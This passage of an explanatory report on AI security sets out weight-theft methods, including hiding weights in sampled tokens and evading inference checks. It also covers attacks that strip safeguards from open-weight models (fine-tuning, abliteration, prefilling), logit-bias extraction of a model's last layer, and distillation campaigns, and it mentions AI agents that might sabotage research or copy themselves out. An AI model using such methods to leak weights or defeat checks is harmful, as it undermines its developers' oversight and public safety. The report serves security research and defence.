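With the strongest compression, the slower link protects the model no better than the fast link protected the uncompressed file. A company that bases its limit on the file's size on disk could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100.

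The table assumes that the thief has the whole link. If ordinary work takes up 95% of a 10-megabit-a-second link, the uncompressed copy takes about a year to send, but the most compressed one takes only three or four days. A thief who crowds out other users' traffic can go faster, but those users may complain that the system is slow.

The company can't keep lowering the limit, because useful answers have to leave through the same link. For a 20-gigabyte copy to take a year to steal, the limit would have to be about 5,000 bits a second. A token of English text is roughly 32 bits, so the entire company could send only about 160 tokens a second, compared with more than 300,000 at 10 megabits a second.

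Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save bandwidth, such as sending out only the model's final answer without its intermediate reasoning. They also say that the method depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs, and that a developer will need other controls where they aren't. A public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is one such case. The limit also does almost nothing to protect documents. If Ding's 2,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes each, they would pass through a 10-megabit link in less than three minutes.

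### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Sending out a huge file may set off an alarm, so a thief may find it safer to hide the weights in the model's answers. The server normally picks each token at random, following the model's probabilities, but someone who controls it can use bits of the weights file to pick tokens instead. If "big" and "large" are equally likely, "big" can stand for 0 and "large" for 1. The answer reads normally, and an accomplice who receives it can turn the words back into bits.

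This is slower than sending the file directly. If every token carries one hidden bit and the link carries 300,000 tokens a second, the fourfold-compressed model takes about five months to leak, and the 20-gigabyte version about six days.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed checking the tokens a server picks. A computer's random choices come from a starting number called a seed, so a second, trusted computer that knows the seed and the prompt can repeat the calculation and see whether the server picked the right token. The two computers sometimes disagree even when the server is working properly, because chips round numbers slightly differently. The check has to allow for these differences, and a thief can hide data only within that allowance.

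On an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, the method left less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden data, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. If it worked equally well on the larger model, the six-day theft would take over three years. But the largest model tested is far smaller than the one in the example. The method also requires that the thief not control the computer that does the checking, so an administrator with access to both machines could defeat it.

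### What the developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies that call for stronger security as models become more dangerous. The policies differ in which attackers they cover.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 controls. These included some of the best measures against insiders, such as two-party authorisation for access to the weights and limits on outbound bandwidth. The standard was meant to protect against criminal groups and many employees, but not against states that specifically target the company. In a revision that same month, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered.

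The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended RAND's security level SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and similar weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. RAND's levels cover insiders only from SL3 up, so the framework recommended protection against insiders for models that could speed up AI research, but not for those that could help with cyberattacks or weapons.

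OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires stronger security controls once a model's abilities reach a level it calls High. After the discovery of the recorder, OpenAI said that its security programme is designed to protect against insiders, cybercriminals and nation states, the Los Angeles Times reported. This promise covers more attackers than Anthropic's 2025 standard did, but it is weaker because it sets no target for how many of their attempts the programme should stop. As a result, nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI has kept it.

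Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 wording may be out of date. They also largely write the rules themselves and judge their own compliance. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, to see how the US government and AI developers could do the same.

### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. If a company gives an agent an engineer's permissions, the agent can do whatever the engineer can, including requesting decryption. A model can't open the file containing its weights just because it runs on them. It receives and produces text, and it needs a tool or a software flaw to reach anything else. A company can therefore reduce the danger by restricting the agent's tools.

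Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider. They expect the most capable models to write and run many of a developer's experiments, and require those experiments to run outside the weight enclaves with few permissions. Signed code and bandwidth limits work the same way against a person or a program. But the draft leaves to later versions any measures specifically for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

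Some of the draft's precautions are speculative. For example, it requires shielded racks in case an advanced model could send out data by varying the weak radio signals that chips give off as they work. The racks must reduce these signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power.

Outsiders could also take over an agent by planting instructions in a document or web page that it reads. The draft requires developers to isolate all outside data until it passes a check for such attacks, but states that the best available checks can't reliably stop a skilled attacker.

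The two-person rule may be weaker when AI agents fill both roles. Unlike two employees, who have different histories and loyalties, two copies of one model have the same weights and may fail in the same way. A planted instruction that tricks one agent into requesting the weights could trick another into approving the request. At least one approval should come from a human who has read the request.

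AI can also help catch insiders. OpenAI said it used its own models to study the recorder and work out which employee had planted it, according to The Korea Times. Thiergart argued that strong containment would give people time to find better solutions, but that no system could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than humans.

### The cost to research

The main objection to all this is that it would slow the research it is supposed to protect. Thiergart, who is trying to make SL5 possible, made much of this case herself. She said that dividing information as strictly as US government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, that government clearances take too long, and that many of the companies' technical staff aren't US citizens. She also didn't expect leading engineers to move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

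Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reached a similar view of what it would take to keep a developer's know-how from highly capable states. Their upper levels of protection could require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Protecting know-how this way is more burdensome than protecting weights, because researchers can do a lot of useful work without touching the weights but can't work without ideas.

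The SL5 rules for weights would still restrict training. Each weight enclave has to stay in one building, and anything too large for the bandwidth limit has to travel between buildings on encrypted drives. A courier who delivers a 2-terabyte drive in a day moves data at an average of 185 megabits a second. That may be enough for an occasional copy of a model, but it is much too slow for training one model across several sites, which normally exchange updates many times an hour. Encryption works well against an insider like the courier, who doesn't need the key.

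A finished model that only needs to be run is easier to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could use proven technology today to build sites that protect a trained model at SL5. The design uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. But RAND recommends such sites only for national security, emergency response and trials, because their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other uses.

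Even SL5 doesn't guarantee complete protection against the most capable states. Thiergart claimed only that developers could make attacks by such states much more expensive.

These objections are much weaker against SL3, which doesn't require desert laboratories or government clearances. Some of the security gains available in 2025 were even simpler. Thiergart said that companies sometimes kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, where limiting the data centre's outbound traffic doesn't protect them.

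## Fine-tuning meant to keep a stolen or released copy from doing harm

Once someone has copied a model's weights, the only protection left is whatever training put into them. Several research groups have tried to strengthen that protection by changing how the model is trained, without encrypting the weights or tying them to a key or a chip. The copy would still run on any suitable computer but would be harder to misuse.

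### Refusals, passwords and tamper resistance

Most developers start with refusal training. They collect harmful requests, pair each one with a polite refusal, and fine-tune the model until the refusal is by far the most likely answer. Many also give the model a safe and a harmful answer to the same request and train it to prefer the safe one. This training works fairly well against people who can only type prompts, but someone with the weights can run the same training with the answers swapped. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that such safeguards break down after a handful of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a few examples.

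A developer can also hide an ability behind a password. Suppose it wants only vetted security firms to use a model's skill at finding software flaws. It fine-tunes the model on expert answers to prompts that contain the password and beginner's answers to prompts that don't. The model then finds flaws skillfully only when the prompt contains the password.

A password-locked model resembles the model locks described earlier, but it is weaker against a thief. Those locks scramble or withhold part of the calculation, whereas a password-locked model has all its working weights in place and is only trained to answer badly without the password. The thief doesn't have to guess the password, because fine-tuning the model on good answers without it should undo that training. This tends to work because, according to a 2023 explanation quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025),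 fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over what the model can already do, and a little more fine-tuning on a related task brings the ability back. A password can still separate trusted customers from others on the developer's own servers, but the developer could do that by checking who has logged in.

Tamper resistance, which means making a safeguard hard to remove, is a more ambitious aim. The safeguard might be a tendency to refuse harmful requests or a lack of knowledge about a dangerous subject.

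### Testing on open-weight models

Researchers can test these safeguards without waiting for a theft, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model has what a thief would have. The main difference is size. Most of the experiments below used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, since each one involves fine-tuning the same model many times. These models are far less capable than the ones a state would want to steal, so the experiments can show whether a safeguard can be removed but reveal little about how much harm the unprotected model could do. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which introduces software for measuring what models can do without their safeguards, public disclosures don't suggest that the makers of open-weight models test this thoroughly.

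### TAR: rehearsing the attack during training

Tamirisa and colleagues called their method Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and first gave it an ordinary safeguard that made it do badly on a dangerous subject. Then they repeated the following round 750 times:

1. The program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
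2. It measures how well the attacked copy handles that material.
3. It works out which change to the weights would make the attacked copy worse at it, and applies that change to the original model.
4. In the same update, it corrects any loss of ordinary ability.

Applying the copy's correction to the original is a shortcut. An exact calculation would take far more computing power because it would have to trace how every change to the original carries through all 64 steps.

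In mathematical terms, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[*L*_TR(attack(θ); *D*_TR)] + λ_retain · *L*_retain(θ; *D*_retain).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| attack(θ) | The weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them |
| E | The average over a set of different simulated attacks |
| *D*_TR | Text on the dangerous subject |
| *L*_TR | The tamper-resistance loss, which is high when the attacked model handles that text confidently |
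| *D*_retain | Ordinary text |
| *L*_retain | The loss on ordinary text |
| λ_TR and λ_retain | How much each of the two losses counts |

The loss on ordinary text has two parts. The first is the usual next-token prediction loss. The second is the squared difference between the model's internal activations on the text and those it had before this training, which discourages changes to how it processes harmless text.

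For biology and cybersecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues gave the tamper-resistance loss a weight of 4 (λ_TR) and the ordinary loss a weight of 1 (λ_retain). If one version of the model has a tamper-resistance loss of 0.3 and an ordinary loss of 2.0, its total loss is 4 × 0.3 + 2.0 = 3.2. A second version with losses of 0.1 and 2.6 has a total of 3.0. The second version is better under TAR because its total is lower, although it is worse at ordinary tasks.

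They also had to choose how to measure *L*_TR. When they rewarded the model whenever the attacker's training went badly, it learned to spoil the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, worked better. A model that gives two tokens a 50% chance each has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that gives them 99% and 1% has about 0.08 bits. High entropy on dangerous text means the model is close to guessing, and TAR eventually kept it high throughout the simulated attack.

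To test the result, they ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most 500 steps long. They measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on expert material related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Guessing gives a score of 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for suppressing knowledge.

| Subject | Score with no safeguard | RMU after attack | TAR after attack | General knowledge without TAR | General knowledge with TAR |
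|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR held up much better than RMU, but it lowered the model's general-knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points, a loss few companies would accept in a product.

TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test requests (61.7% according to the paper's text), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against attackers who trained only a small add-on to the model, or who used learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) that TAR had not been trained against.

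### TamperBench: 21 models and nine attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) soon questioned such tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They examined several methods claimed to make safeguards durable enough for published weights, and concluded that evaluating these defences is extremely difficult and that the tests can easily make a safeguard seem more durable than it is. A developer has to show that no affordable attack works, because a single successful one is enough to defeat the safeguard.

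*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a common test of how well models resist tampering. It applied nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose makers had added defences. Six of the attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, two on harmless ones, and one altered the model's internal values while it was running.

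For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that weakened the safeguards most. They scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. They also rejected any attack that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. Without that limit, one attack on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model that impaired may comply with any request but can give little useful help.

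At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models. Every model's worst score was above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no safer. In a smaller trial, harmful fine-tuning on 64 examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93.

TAR's published model lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but before any attack it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Since MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, 18% isn't far above guessing. Some of TAR's resistance to attack may come from this damage to the model's general ability.

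Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models. Four left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others ruined the Llama models, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, which lowered the score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Under the full-strength attack, no combination of settings they tried brought the score below 0.82.

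That contrast helps explain why published claims vary so much. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers put the most any defence withstands at several hundred.

However, a high harmfulness score shows only that a model has stopped refusing and gives detailed, plausible answers, since nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

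### Attacks that need no further training

TAR and similar defences assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav asked whether fine-tuning is necessary in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026). Most models learn much harmful material before anyone trains them to refuse, so an attacker may only need to stop the model from refusing.

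They tested two known methods, abliteration and prefilling, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its ordinary refusal training, with TAR, and with a defence called SEAM. Abliteration edits the weights to remove an internal signal that accompanies refusals. Prefilling starts the model's answer with a few cooperative words and lets the model continue. SEAM trains the model so that changes that make it more harmful also make it worse at everything else, which should leave an attacker who fine-tunes it with a useless model.

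The table shows how often each version gave harmful answers to three sets of harmful requests, before and after abliteration. The last column gives each version's pre-attack score on MMLU, an easier test related to MMLU-Pro.

| Version | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% | 63.0% |
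| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% | 47.4% |

SEAM offered almost no protection, because only fine-tuning triggers its defense. Abliteration lowered its MMLU score by only 1.5 points. TAR resisted better, but again with a large loss of general knowledge. Prefilling alone had much less effect than abliteration and never raised the rate for these 8-billion-weight models by more than 10 points.

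These figures assume a persistent attacker, because Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. With only ten versions, chosen on a separate set of requests, the attack still achieved about 85% of its full success on average. TAR's results are also less certain than the table suggests. The table gives success rates after the full attack of 33% on HarmBench and 62% on AdvBench, but the paper elsewhere gives 77% and 68%. The abstract's claim that success rates started "below 10%" is also inconsistent with TAR's 29% on HarmBench before any attack.

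To counter the new attack, Kuo and colleagues proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to abliteration. During training, the program repeatedly abliterates a copy of the model and adjusts the original so that abliterated copies give fewer harmful answers.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Harmful answers after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
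| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67% |

Each defence helps mainly against the attack used in its training. Even with both defences, an attacker can get harmful answers to about two thirds of the requests. ART can also make a model refuse harmless requests. It raised the rate of such refusals from 0 to 11% on a small Gemma model from Google, although adding ART to TAR lowered the rate.

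On the same model, TAR allowed harmful answers to 83% of the BeaverTails requests after abliteration in this experiment, but only 26% in the earlier one. The difference probably comes from how the researchers trained each copy, and it means a developer can't assume its own TAR model will match a published result.

The recent paper *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a test, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal values with much less effort.

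### Rehearsing longer attacks

TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps, but a real attacker can easily run 2,000. Simulating longer attacks takes a lot of compute because TAR starts new attacks for every update. For example, 15,000 updates with a 300-step attack for each would require 4.5 million attack steps.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a cheaper method called PATCHER. It runs one 300-step attack and records the attack vector δ, which is the difference between the attacked weights and the original ones. It then reuses δ for the next 1,000 updates, minimising

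α · *L*(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · *L*(θ),

where *L* measures how far the model is from giving safe answers and α is 0.5. The first part keeps the model safe after the attack, and the second keeps it safe when nobody has attacked it. Fifteen such rounds provide 15,000 updates for only 4,500 attack steps. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary refusal training and 2.5 for TAR.

PATCHER gave little protection when the rehearsed attacks lasted 50 steps. Protection improved rapidly as the researchers lengthened the attacks to 300 steps, with smaller gains beyond that. The researchers then fine-tuned each finished model for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful examples and mathematics problems. They report that the smallest model gave 53 to 68% fewer harmful answers with PATCHER than with the next best method, ordinary refusal training. The table gives the average rate of harmful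 answers over three sets of requests.

| Test | Ordinary refusal training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 1.5 billion weights | 51% | 21% |
| Model with 4 billion weights | 54% | 28% |
| Model with 8 billion weights | 77% | 46% |
| Smallest model, attacker uses a higher learning rate | 80% | 64% |
| Smallest model, attacker trains on pairs of good and bad answers | 41–47% | 42–45% |
| Smallest model, original attack, four other AI judges | 14–22% | 10–17% |

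The protection is real but much weaker on the largest model, and an attacker can get around most of it by changing the fine-tuning method. Training on pairs of answers eliminated PATCHER's advantage.

The last row raises a different problem, which is that the headline figures depend heavily on the choice of judge. The researchers used an AI model, Qwen3-Max, to decide which answers were harmful. When four other AI models judged the same experiment, PATCHER still beat ordinary refusal training, but its advantage shrank from about 60% to about 25%. A human check of Qwen3-Max's verdicts found that roughly 20% to 25% of the answers it labeled harmful were not.

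TAR did very badly in this study. After the attack, the smallest model with TAR gave harmful answers to 80 to 94% of requests, far more than the same model with ordinary refusal training. In Kuo and colleagues' fine-tuning test, however, TAR was the best of the five existing defences. The results probably differ partly because Kuo and colleagues added TAR to models that already refused harmful requests, while the PATCHER researchers added it to models that had never learned to refuse them. Qi and colleagues had warned about this kind of difference.

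### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

All these defences are meant to suppress something the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from learning about dangerous biology at all. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with documents on that subject removed.

Their filter first searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. In the two-stage version, a small language model classifies the rest to determine which to remove. The stricter version removes all of the rest, about 8% of the main training data. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

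The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On dangerous biology, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. That format matters because a model that sees all the options can beat the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions.

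They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted, and O'Brien and colleagues put their resistance at more than ten times that of the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal values for dangerous text.

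A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. The filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this weakness matters less when the information is easy to find, because the attacker could search for it without the model. But an attacker who has the documents may still need the model's help to understand them.

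They also trained the models on documents containing false information about dangerous biology, and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. This training often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps by making them better at guessing.

Filtering could also control access more securely than a password. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and give the model access to it only for trusted users. Someone who stole the weights would then get a model without that knowledge, although they could try to steal the database too.

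Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. Knowledge of how particular viruses spread is easier to filter out because it appears in a limited number of specialised documents. Skill at breaking into computers overlaps with ordinary programming, so a developer could hardly remove it without making the model worse at the work customers pay for. Filtering also can't help a model that has already finished training. Several leading developers have said that they filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that, as of August 2025, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the results.

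### The cost of removing a safeguard

The defenders' best reply to these results is that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Despite their warnings, Qi and colleagues accept that durable safeguards could raise an attacker's costs even when the attacker has the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues set the upper limit on those costs at the cost of training a model. An attacker who had to spend a large fraction of that could instead train a model with no safeguards.

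The tested attacks are far below that limit. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, and their longest attack used about 1/1,800 as many. The table applies the same proportions to a model that cost $78 million to train, the figure RAND cited for GPT-4.

| Fine-tuning | Tokens | Share of training | Equivalent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps, the usual length in the TAR tests | About 15 million | 1/36,000 | About $2,200 |
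| 10,000 steps, which the filtered models resisted | 305 million | 1/1,800 | About $43,000 |
| Training from scratch | 550 billion | All | $78 million |

These figures are rough. They assume that every step processes as much text as in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, and that a model trained on more text takes proportionally more fine-tuning to attack, though it may well take less. The figures also leave out the work of finding suitable examples and trying different settings.

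On RAND's scale, the 500-step attack is well within the $10,000 budget of an opportunistic professional (OC2). Even if TAR worked perfectly against it, a criminal syndicate with $1 million could fine-tune for hundreds of times as long. Of the two, only the syndicate could afford the 10,000-step attack, but abliteration needs no training.

Even the longest attack on a small model is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, which would cost $136 at a rental price of $4 per GPU-hour. An amateur with $1,000 could run it for seven times as long, and nobody has shown whether the filtered models would resist an attack that long.

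Making safeguards harder to remove helps more against people who aren't trying very hard to remove them. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own harmless data can weaken the refusals by accident, as Hossain and colleagues confirmed, and a defence that survives light fine-tuning would prevent some of those accidents. A determined attacker has to remove the safeguards only once and can then give the altered model to anyone.

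A thief inside the developer's network might not need to remove the safeguards at all. Developers often keep copies of a model from earlier stages of training, and a copy from before the refusal training or TAR has no such safeguards. The developer would have to delete those copies or guard them as carefully as the finished model. If the developer filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data, the earlier copies lack it too, but a thief could still steal an unfiltered version if the developer had trained one for trusted customers.

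## Withholding parts of the output to prevent copying

Distillation copies a model's abilities from its answers alone, so protecting the weights doesn't prevent it. The provider has to give answers to every paying customer, but it can hide the probabilities from which the model picked each token and the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Hiding the probabilities also helps against a different attack, which steals a small part of the weights through the interface.

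### Stealing a layer with ordinary queries

A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its last layer multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The hidden state is much shorter than the list of scores. In the smallest LLaMA model, for example, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the list of scores has 32,000.

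Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this difference in length to work out the size of the hidden state in five OpenAI models. Suppose a tiny model has a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens. Token A's score is the first number, B's is the second, C's is their sum, and D's is twice the first minus the second. Three prompts might give these results:

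| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An attacker who sees only the scores can notice that the third row is twice the first row plus the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two rows, because two hidden numbers determine all four scores. The table's rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here it is 2, the size of the hidden state.

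With a real model, the attacker sends more prompts than the hidden state has numbers and calculates the rank of the resulting table. Chips round their results slightly, so no row is an exact combination of the others, and the attacker must count only differences too large to be rounding errors. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open-weight models, and for five of them the estimate of the hidden state's size was off by at most one. For the smallest version of GPT-2, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

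The same table of scores reveals the last layer's weights, but only up to an unknown transformation. For example, doubling every weight in the layer and halving every hidden state would leave the scores unchanged, so an attacker who has only the scores can't tell the two versions apart.

No commercial interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of displayed all the scores. OpenAI's showed the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could combine these features to recover the hidden scores. Suppose the most likely token has a score of 7 and an unlikely one has a score of 2. The attacker adds 20 to the unlikely token's score, making it 22, which puts the token among the top five. The two log-probabilities now differ by 15. Subtracting the 20 gives −5, the true difference between the scores. The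 attacker can reconstruct the whole list by repeating this with four new tokens per query.

| OpenAI model | Size of hidden state | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

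OpenAI, which had given permission, confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the layer itself only for ada and babbage, then deleted the data. They did not extract it from the other three models, to protect the weights. The paper's abstract mentions only the $2,000 estimate for one version of GPT-3.5, although the other version would have cost four times as much.

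The last layer is a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA, it has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, just under 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-weight version, it is about 0.4%. Nobody can run a model with the last layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, although the size of the hidden state is a clue to the size of the whole model, which OpenAI and Google keep secret.

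### How the providers closed the gap

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities isn't enough if customers can still set a bias. An attacker can raise one token's bias until that token becomes the model's answer, and the bias needed shows how far the token's score was below the top score. Working without the probabilities makes the attack about ten times more expensive, which for ada would still be only about $40.

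A provider can stop the attack by removing the bias option, but customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as making a model choose from a fixed set of answers. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing the option with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of those uses. A provider could also let customers see probabilities or set a bias, but not both in the same query. Adding random noise to the scores would also work, but it would make them less accurate for everyone.

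These fixes are easy to implement and address a narrow problem. They add security that encrypting the weights can't, because the attack doesn't use the weights file. They offer much less protection against distillation.

### How answers alone can train a copy

The copier fine-tunes its own model (the student) on the replies of the original (the teacher). For each token in a reply, the program checks what probability the student gave it and adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. It minimises the loss

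*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the teacher's token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the student gives it. If the student gives a token a 20% chance, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. Once training has raised the chance to 60%, it adds only 0.51.

The teacher's probabilities would make copying more efficient, because they show how likely every alternative was at each step. But a copier can estimate them by asking often enough. If a teacher writes "big" in 70 replies out of 100 and "large" in the other 30, a student trained on those replies will learn roughly the same proportions.

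Hiding the reasoning is a bigger obstacle to copying. A student model trained only on "24 × 17 = 408" can memorise the result, but if its training data also includes the steps 24 × 10 = 240, 24 × 7 = 168 and 240 + 168 = 408, it can learn a method that works for other numbers. The leading commercial models write thousands of tokens of such reasoning for a hard question, and their providers typically show customers only a short summary.

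### The campaigns Anthropic described

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Anthropic's stated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies on politically sensitive subjects | Coordinated traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to specific researchers |
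| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use and image analysis, and later Claude's hidden reasoning | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that manage large pools of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Across the three campaigns, accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a per-account limit would have caught few of them. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking for very similar prompts from many accounts. Anthropic was still watching MiniMax's campaign when it released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half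 its traffic to that model.

Anthropic has since reported much larger numbers. In June it accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September it had raised the figure to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, from over 3,500 accounts (Infobae, 2026, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto*). That averages about 43,000 exchanges per account, far more than in February. Anthropic linked the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

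Anthropic also attributed 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, about 80 times the total it had reported in February. Part of the increase may come from better detection. But if the later figures are right, exposing the campaigns in February did not stop the copying.

According to Infobae's account of the September report, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model. This traffic would be harder to detect because ordinary questions from real people would lack the repetition that exposed the earlier campaigns.

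### Replies and missing evidence

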